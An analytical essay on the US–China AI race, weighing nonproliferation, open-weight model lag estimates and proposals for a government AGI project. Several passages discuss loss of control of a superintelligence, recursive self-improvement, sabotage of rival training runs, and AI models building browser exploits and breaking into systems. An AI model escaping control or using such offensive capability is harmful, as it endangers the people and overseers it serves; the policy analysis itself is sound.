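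Fearon argues convincingly that an early lead in AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear power, but he accepts that it could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. AI-enhanced targeting might similarly help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A short lead in a few organisations could therefore decide a particular war. That is far less than Aschenbrenner promises the leader, but Taiwan's fate would be reason enough for the United States to care about such a lead.

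Fearon thinks the main danger from AGI is that individuals and small groups could use it to make biological or chemical weapons or to run campaigns that destroy trust within a society. The United States and China would both have reason to prevent the spread of such weapons, but he expects cooperation to be extremely difficult because the same technology has so many peaceful uses.

### What leaders believe

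Other contributors to the Perry World House and RAND papers think the race could be dangerous even if no state can gain a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a leader who wrongly thought a rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it. Miles Brundage, who expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, warns that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which neither side knows how capable the other's systems are. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could make war less likely by giving states a shared understanding of the risks.

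Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a race tends to discourage. METR could not publish most of what it found at one cooperative American company, and intelligence agencies would be far more secretive about a cyber programme. A shorter period of uncertainty would also give governments less time to protect their nuclear forces, the response Fearon relies on.

Horowitz thinks a surprise attack to stop a rival from reaching AGI is very unlikely. The attacker would have to believe that AGI brings a sudden jump in power, that coming second is worthless, and that it knows exactly what to strike and when. If a leader had even a little doubt that AGI would cancel out everything their country had, Horowitz expects them to try to catch up before risking war with a nuclear power. How attractive catching up looks depends largely on how many months behind they think they are.

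## Whether a lead can be kept: copying and nonproliferation

A state that has fallen behind in AI can train its own model, steal the leader's, or download one that a company has released. Nonproliferation policies are meant to close these routes by limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. If none of these policies works, the leader in a race to AGI may have only a few months before its rivals have something similar.

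### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance, which is one reason they reject a Manhattan Project for AGI. Terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what terrorists can obtain.

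Hendrycks and colleagues start with chips, which they would treat like enriched uranium. Anyone selling advanced AI chips would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm the chips were still there, and satellite images would help find undeclared sites. Chips could also estimate their own location by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if they were in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this focus by citing a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computation used to train a model and its score on standard benchmarks.

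They also want companies to protect model weights better, by vetting staff and restricting access, to stop terrorists as well as insiders who believe AI should be free. They think stopping the most capable states is implausible, because the effort could take years and drive away many Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. They worry more about publication than about theft by a superpower, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

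They recommend that companies keeping models on their own servers use filters to block dangerous requests and identity checks to give legitimate scientists fuller access. They would make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse rather than require a licence to develop AI, because good safety practice changes too quickly for a licensing agency to keep up.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

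In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already public. Many organisations share their code, data and training methods, and even the high cost of training a leading model is insignificant to a state. Preventing the spread of capable AI would therefore require unprecedented international coordination. The argument is a good one about states but weaker about terrorists. Few terrorists could train a frontier model, so they would have to get one from somebody else, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues worry so much about theft and open release.

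Narayanan and Kapoor add that training costs keep falling as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. Monitoring large data centres becomes less useful if smaller ones are enough to train capable models. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and the two scored 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about one eleventh of the computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have saved computation through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. But distillation would itself be a way around a limit on chips. The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues report is compatible with this, since it covers models of very different sizes and does not mean that a given amount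 of computation always produces the same ability.

Another objection is that enforcement would have to become stricter over time, because criminals can ignore licences and capable models keep getting easier to obtain. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether supporters of nonproliferation would accept government approval of every new model, or limits on researchers moving between countries. They note that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that society has sometimes accepted more control, as when terrorists' use of dynamite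 led to wider surveillance by the FBI.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want licences for developing AI, and their proposed ban on open release covers only models above a danger threshold. But general models tend to get better at virology as they improve at other things. A ban that affected no current model could eventually cover every leading open-weight one, unless developers learned to remove the dangerous knowledge reliably.

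Narayanan and Kapoor also think concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw can expose them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. One leak of a model's weights could defeat a nonproliferation policy. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access they need to study safety. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so some concentration would exist without nonproliferation, and only the additional concentration is an argument against it.

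Finally, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable partly because uranium is hard to enrich. They call chip export controls "a modest intervention", since countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. But they think the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because people can download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one over the internet.

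"AI as Normal Technology" concedes that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, but opposes it because it would worsen the risks the paper considers more realistic, such as the concentration of power.

### How long a lead lasts

Researchers can measure how quickly the leaders' abilities spread by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. It treated the two models as tied if the open one scored higher in at least 5 percent of resampled results. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher instead gave a longer lag.

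The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with the closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, measured the gap between open and closed models by the length of task that AI can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score.

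| Estimate | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
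| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

The estimates do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber lag, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range, but he used a different test, so the lag has not necessarily grown. On one test it looks shorter. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier, succeeded in 56. Anthropic ran this test while publicly warning about GLM-5.3, a competitor's product, so it had a motive to emphasise results that made the model look dangerous.

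Most of the figures probably understate the true lag. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may serve degraded versions, which would overstate the gap. The leading laboratories also have unreleased models. And a model's lag is smallest on the day of its release and grows as time passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in a month.

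The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these figures also roughly indicate the American lead over China. Raschka's measure, which leaves out unreleased models on both sides, put that lead at about three months in December 2026, below the upper limit of six to twelve months that Narayanan and Kapoor gave in 2025. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American ban on open release would therefore have removed Ergo and left the stronger Chinese model available to everybody.

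### What four months are worth

A short lag does not settle whether a lead matters, because its value depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that the length of task AI can handle doubles every D months, and a rival is L months behind. The leader can then handle tasks longer than the rival's by a factor of:

2^(L ÷ D)

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a four-month lag is one doubling. If progress speeds up for everyone and the lag stays at four months, the capability gap grows quickly.

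| Time for task length to double | Leader's tasks when the rival can handle 10 hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 14 hours | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 20 hours | 2 |
| 2 months | 40 hours | 4 |
| 1 month | 160 hours | 16 |

The lag may change, though. If rivals mainly copy published methods or learn from the leader's products, faster progress gives them more to copy, and better AI could help them copy it sooner. But if they have to wait for chips or a long training run, faster progress could widen the gap in capability even if the lag in months stayed the same.

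The gap would grow faster if only the leader sped up. Suppose the length of tasks each side's AI can handle doubles every four months, and the rival is four months behind. Then the leader's doubling time falls to two months, perhaps because AI has taken over more of its research, while the rival's stays at four. A year later, the leader can handle tasks 16 times as long as the rival's, up from twice as long, but the lag in time has only doubled, from four months to eight.

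Mozilla's figures, by contrast, suggest that open models are catching up with closed ones. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimate that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models would now handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, and open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. This extrapolation is fragile because open models may slow down once they have less left to copy.

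Progress also comes in jumps that an average lag can hide. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A rival four months behind by the calendar could therefore be much further behind in what its AI can do.

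In April 2026, AISI recorded two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate of how far open models lag did not predict whether they would match these jumps. By October, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's Chrome test, so Mythos Preview's jump gave Anthropic only a temporary advantage on at least one kind of attack.

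### Chips as a bottleneck

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is too strong. Nothing physical stops people from copying a finished model, but they need chips to train a new model or to run any model on a large scale, and only a few companies can make the best chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on both the number and the capability of the AI systems it can run. If China had a copy of the best American model but a tenth of the chips, it could run only about a tenth as many artificial researchers. Chip controls might therefore preserve an American advantage even after the lead in models disappeared.

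Even a single copy can be hard to run. According to Tom's Hardware, the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up for it with 64 or more specialised chips. On a general index, the best open model that fits on one server scores about 10 points lower than the top open model, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points lower.

This would stop most criminals from running Kimi K3 on their own machines, but they could rent access to it. AISI ran simulated network attacks in which a model could process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI reads and writes. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. Tracking chip shipments would not affect criminals who rent access unless the companies renting out the chips also checked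 who was using them and for what.

The comparison with uranium also fails over time, because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability shrinks every year, while the amount of enriched uranium in a bomb does not. Governments would have to keep tightening their limits on chips, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, or accept that the limits can delay only the newest capabilities.

Nobody knows how much the existing controls have achieved. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so every estimate in the table of lags comes from a period when some controls were in force. Without those controls, the lag might have been one month or still four.

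### Time for defenders

Defenders can use the months before a capability spreads. AISI calls this lag "preparation time", in which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair their weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, saying that well-run government testing of models before release could tilt the balance toward defenders by giving them more time.

Governments and companies tried to use a lead this way in December 2026. The National Security Agency and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they expected criminals and hostile states to gain the capability and urged industry to upgrade faster. The Times of Israel's *‘Do not underestimate’: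 Tech giants issue urgent encryption warning* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare and others then called on organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by future quantum computers, "as soon as possible".

A few months is a short time to replace encryption in banks, hospitals and power companies, and the agencies gave no timetable. Some of the replacements also look less secure than before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that unreleased Claude models found an algorithm that in theory solves some of the mathematical problems behind two post-quantum standards. Anthropic could not turn the algorithm into a practical attack and shared the result with outside cryptographers and the government. If an open-weight model had had the same ability, anyone who downloaded it could have looked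 for such an algorithm first.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Software companies that use their lead to find flaws therefore also have to deliver the fixes faster, before attackers can exploit them.

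Restrictions on open-weight models would take tools away from some defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points can be true, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

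A leader can also use its lead to make its AI safer, which is part of Aschenbrenner's case for having one. The Straits Times reports that in early December Anthropic postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to tighten security and safety. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day gap Raschka measured between the best closed and open models. Anthropic's unreleased models may make its lead longer than that, but it could not take many such pauses without losing its lead unless its rivals paused too.

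### Controls that leak

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect perfect enforcement. They present features that would let chips check their own location as a way to reduce how many working chips smugglers obtain. Whether imperfect controls are worth having depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

Suppose defenders need 10 months to prepare for a new capability, and open-weight models acquire it after 4. Attackers then have 6 months to use it against people who are not ready. If nonproliferation controls keep open-weight models from acquiring it until month 7, that period shrinks to 3 months. But if the controls also make governments complacent, so that preparation takes 13 months, it is 6 months again. If nobody prepares, the controls only delay the harm.

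Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if society relies mainly on nonproliferation, it may grow complacent and neglect its resilience, so one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could cause instability and greater damage. This is a good argument against relying on controls but a weaker one against having any, since a government could track chips and test new models while also helping hospitals repair their software.

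The proposed ban on releasing expert-level virology models might be worth having even if it only delayed their spread, because a single engineered pandemic could do enormous damage and the delay would allow time for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The ban would need China's agreement to work. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would have reason to agree, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear material from others while threatening each other with nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather control the materials and equipment that any bioterrorist needs, with or without AI. The two approaches are compatible, but controls on materials do not depend on every developer keeping its weights private.

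Leaky controls are less useful against a rival state than against terrorists. Delaying terrorists by three months is valuable if hospitals use the time well, but delaying China by three months does not in itself give a decisive advantage. Blocking espionage completely could lengthen the delay, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the attempt would also drive many of the researchers who created the lead out of American laboratories.

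## The case against a Manhattan Project or nationalisation

A government that cannot stop rivals from copying its companies' AI could try to win the race by taking charge of AI development itself. Supporters of this idea usually cite the Manhattan Project, which took about three years to produce a bomb.

### The proposals

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI that is less drastic than the name suggests. It asked Congress to "establish and fund" the programme, mainly through multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The companies would stay private, and the government would pay them to work faster.

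In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether they needed a government-led AGI programme, and that the US government would commit fully to one. He calls this programme "the Project". He does not think the government has to buy the laboratories, which could join more or less voluntarily through defence contracts or a joint venture, provided that national security officials ran the programme.

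*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a single government project is unrealistic. The AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, which makes it unlike nuclear research or any industry a government has nationalised. For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues write that the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 percent of American GDP, and the same share of today's economy would be about $120 billion. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the government will gain influence over the laboratories gradually, by choosing among many policy levers.

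The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how those levers could build up. The government first demands information, such as test results and details of large computing clusters, and then makes some releases conditional on its approval. Later it sets up classified development and directs chips and electricity to chosen projects. It considers taking ownership only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes. A government can therefore control a laboratory without owning it, by deciding who may use its models and for what, and it can own shares in a company without making any of the company's decisions.

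### No finish line

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a Manhattan Project for AGI "misguided on many levels". The original project had a sensible goal because everyone could see whether it had succeeded and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They argue that AGI would have neither property.

Narayanan and Kapoor give OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025, as an example. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called it a "jagged AGI". Others saw marginal improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the two groups were thinking about different kinds of work, since the gap between a model's general ability and a useful product varies greatly from one field to another.

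Better definitions would not solve the problem, in their view. A definition based on AI's effects on the world can be checked only after society has adopted the technology. One based on whether a machine understands things as people do depends on internal properties that are very hard to observe. One based on test scores encourages developers to build models that do well on tests but may be useless at work. A government running an AGI project would therefore have "no way to know when the goal has been reached" or how much more to spend.

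This objection is strong against the commission's proposal for AI that surpasses the best human minds at every task, because nobody could confirm that without trying the AI in every job. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, because his route to superintelligence runs through AI that does AI research, and a laboratory could notice its own research speeding up. The speed-up would be less obvious than an explosion, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had a wide margin of error, but governments often pay for things they can measure only roughly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, which would be of little use if nobody could detect it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this loop, so a developer might have AGI while being far from recursive self-improvement, or the reverse. A project could respond by aiming for automated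 research instead of AGI.

An AGI project would also be hard to end. The Manhattan Project was meant to help win a war, but an AGI project would have no agreed test of success, so officials would have no obvious date for lifting secrecy or giving up emergency powers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar worry about strict controls on AI. They warn that other powerful digital technologies will follow, and that if each one justifies new restrictions, the government's power over what people can build, publish and research will permanently expand.

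### Value in many private uses

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world through "millions of boring little business process adaptations and policy tweaks". A central project would build a better model, as private companies are already doing, but would not make these adaptations. Their example is Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. One of its important innovations was an interface that lets programmers check the AI's work at different levels of detail. Other industries have different obstacles, and a team in a secure government facility would be badly placed to discover them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think growth depends on the slowest sector, so a much better model would not be enough. They compare this to steam power, which alone was not enough to give the Roman Empire an industrial revolution.

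That is a good argument against a project whose purpose is economic growth. It has less force against one whose purpose is military.

People who hold the normal-technology view could cite history. The American armed forces came to depend on electricity and computers without the government nationalising either industry. The Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, but the University of Pennsylvania built it, and private firms later supplied most military machines. There were exceptions, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that supplied the Manhattan Project's uranium plants. The comparison also assumes that AI resembles electricity and computers, which is part of the dispute. Advocates of a race think superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons, whose design the government kept under its own control.

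### Secrecy and concentration

A project meant to beat China would have to be secret. Secrecy would slow adoption, because firms cannot build products on a model they are not allowed to use. It would also limit safety research to people with clearance. Narayanan and Kapoor made this second point against nonproliferation, but it applies more strongly to a single project, which would have even fewer insiders than a handful of companies.

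Narayanan and Kapoor make a further objection to central control in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Developers who do not trust users to make safety decisions tend to hand those decisions to the AI, then give it more autonomy and more access to sensitive data so that it can judge better. Narayanan and Kapoor think this increases the risk that the controls are meant to reduce, because a system with more access and autonomy can do more harm.

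Private companies can be secretive too, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed, so the fair comparison is between corporate and state secrecy. State secrecy would probably be worse, because criminal penalties would enforce it and outside researchers could not expect to be invited in.

China's behaviour gives some support to the view that central control has serious drawbacks. According to The Cairo Review, Beijing could seize its leading laboratories far more easily than Washington could, but it has good reason to steer them instead. The laboratories depend on elite engineers, commercial customers, open research networks and freedom to experiment, and a nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers. Chinese policy documents emphasise recruiting talent and supporting private firms. If this reading is right, an American Project would be racing against companies, since China has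 no equivalent.

### Critics who accept superintelligence

Other critics grant the premises of the race argument but reject its conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue, without defending these assumptions, that anyone who accepts them should be afraid to race.

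Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in military capability, because if capability rose gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, or a nuclear power could still threaten to retaliate. Fearon doubts that AGI would undermine deterrence. If he is right, the reason for racing largely disappears, and so does much of the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe.

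If superintelligence did meet both conditions, they see three dangers:

- War between great powers. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited.
- Loss of control. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. The jump in capability that makes it decisive is also the condition under which controlling it is hardest, and a race leaves less time to learn how.
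- Concentration of power. Whoever controlled the system would gain unprecedented power at home as well as abroad, and a rushed, secret project would leave the public with no say.

A state has to get past all three to win. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of getting past each, it would succeed only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

#### A dilemma of trust

Katzke and Futerman think states deciding whether to race to AGI face a trust dilemma, in which each state most wants both to hold back and races only if it expects the other to. Advocates of a race often treat the decision as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The table ranks the outcomes for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

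| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the ranks measure how good each outcome is, and the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always better by one point, so trust doesn't affect the choice.

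How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before doing so itself depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If that outcome were worth −6 instead of 1, the state would need to be about 89 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman assume that the advantage is decisive, which makes being left behind very bad, so under their own assumption a state would need a great deal of trust in its rival.

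They hope to create that trust through verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that states have managed to verify past agreements under those conditions. This looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now. In 2026 Anthropic's public model Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5, which the company considered too dangerous for general release. An inspector would have trouble telling which was the civilian project. A government-run Project on a separate site might be easier to monitor, but it would also be easier to attack.

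#### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect other states to respond to a bid for dominance, but they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. A state that sees a rival trying to gain a monopoly on power could secretly degrade its training runs, or bomb its data centres if necessary, and they think knowing this would deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think maintaining deterrence requires measures such as clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for each side to see what the other is building.

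If Horowitz is right that a surprise attack is very unlikely, then the threat of sabotage is a weak deterrent, and one of the main objections to a Project, that it would provoke such an attack, is also weak.

The threat of sabotage also does not depend on who owns the laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way, and a rival who feared one of them would have the same reason to sabotage it. Their argument therefore opposes a bid for dominance rather than nationalisation itself. A government might nationalise its laboratories to slow them down, which could reassure a rival.

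### Same conclusion, opposed premises

Narayanan and Kapoor think a Project would achieve too little to be worth the cost, while Katzke and Futerman think it might achieve so much that it would start a war or destroy democracy. They agree only in opposing a Project, and new evidence about AI would divide them.

| If AI turned out to give | Normal-technology critics | Critics who accept superintelligence |
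|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains over decades | Oppose a Project as a waste that slows adoption | Have little to fear from one, since no state gains a decisive advantage |
| A limited military lead within months | Lose the argument from slow adoption in the military | Lose the argument that rivals would fear for their survival |
| A sudden, decisive advantage | Lose most of their case, apart from the dangers of concentration | Oppose a race more strongly |

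Katzke and Futerman want an international agreement not to pursue superintelligence, backed by inspection and enforcement. Some people who share their concerns have proposed a worldwide moratorium or a single international project. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation because it puts control of a general-purpose technology in very few hands, and they would object to either proposal for the same reason.

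The two arguments, which together seem to show that a Project would be either useless or too dangerous, do not cover the case in the middle row. An AI that helped China disable American forces around Taiwan would not threaten America's survival, and it would not take decades to matter. Neither argument gives a government much reason to ignore that possibility, though the sensible response might be a targeted military programme rather than one that aims at AGI.

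### The best replies

The strongest argument for state control is the risk of theft. A company can vet its staff and encrypt its models, but a foreign intelligence service can bribe or threaten employees and tamper with equipment before it arrives. Governments have counterintelligence agencies, classified networks and long experience with such attacks. If a model could do AI research on its own, a single theft might give a rival the whole lead. Narayanan and Kapoor's usual answer, that rivals catch up within months anyway, is less convincing if those months are decisive.

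But state protection is not reliable either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues think stopping theft by the most capable states is implausible. Defence contractors protect classified work under government rules and remain private, so the risk of theft is a better argument for government security at the laboratories than for taking them over.

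Another reply is that private companies should not hold this much power. If superintelligence could determine the fate of nations, it is hard to justify leaving it with an unelected chief executive. A government at least has elections and courts, but it also has an army and a police force, and courts and legislators would find it difficult to oversee a secret project. In a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. If the government had owned Anthropic, nobody outside government could have refused. However, people who dislike a company's limits on the military cannot vote the company out.

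A government could also control how fast AI is developed. Competing laboratories are reluctant to pause their work for safety, and can take few pauses like Anthropic's in December without falling behind. A single American project would have no domestic rival and could use part of its lead to make its AI safe, which would reduce the loss of control that Katzke and Futerman fear. But it would still have a foreign rival, and it would slow down only if its leaders wanted to. The government could also set limits for every company without owning any, as it would under Narayanan's proposed rule against closed-loop self-improvement.

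The present administration shows little sign of wanting to slow down. Jay Clayton, who leads its new AI task force, told the Wall Street Journal in October that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

### What the United States has done

By December 2026 the American government had taken many steps towards more influence over AI, but none of them amounted to nationalisation.

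#### Programmes and promises

Trump's executive order of November 2025 described the Genesis Mission as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and use AI to speed up research, with private companies as partners. Because the government takes nothing from the companies and the aim is to apply AI to science, the mission is closer to the adoption policies that Ding favours than to Aschenbrenner's Project.

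The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology executives signed in September 2026, is even further from nationalisation. The companies promised to police themselves, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which Khaleej Times reports he modelled on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces. In practice it is a committee led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Its charter calls for stronger responses to AI incidents under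 existing legal powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not be an AI research laboratory. The force could still recommend something more drastic, and it may be inclined to see AI as a security matter because an intelligence chief leads it.

#### Ownership

The US government has been buying stakes in private companies at an unusual rate. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, and notes that Congress did not approve the investments. The largest is a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Trump has suggested doing the same with AI laboratories, telling Time magazine, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed offering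 the government 5 percent of his company, with other AI companies giving similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026).

Such stakes would legally be ownership, but owning 5 percent of a company does not let the government decide what it builds. Altman's plan was meant to give the public a share of the profits. The larger worry is fairness. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS that a government with shares in one company could favour it over competitors while also regulating them all. A government with shares in the leading laboratories would also lose money if it made them slow down.

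#### Control without ownership

The dispute with Anthropic came closer to nationalisation in substance. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology after it refused to drop its two limits, as Dubach reports in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. The government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had warned that he could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry.

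The designation was meant to make Anthropic give up its say over how the military used its models, even though refusing to buy from a company is the opposite of taking it over. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as a worrying example of state control. The pressure had limits, since commanders used Claude in the war on Iran the same year and Anthropic earned more in the third quarter than in the whole first half. Dubach compares AI laboratories with Lockheed, which now gets 92.5 percent of its revenue from government contracts. A company that dependent on the government could hardly have refused to give up its say.

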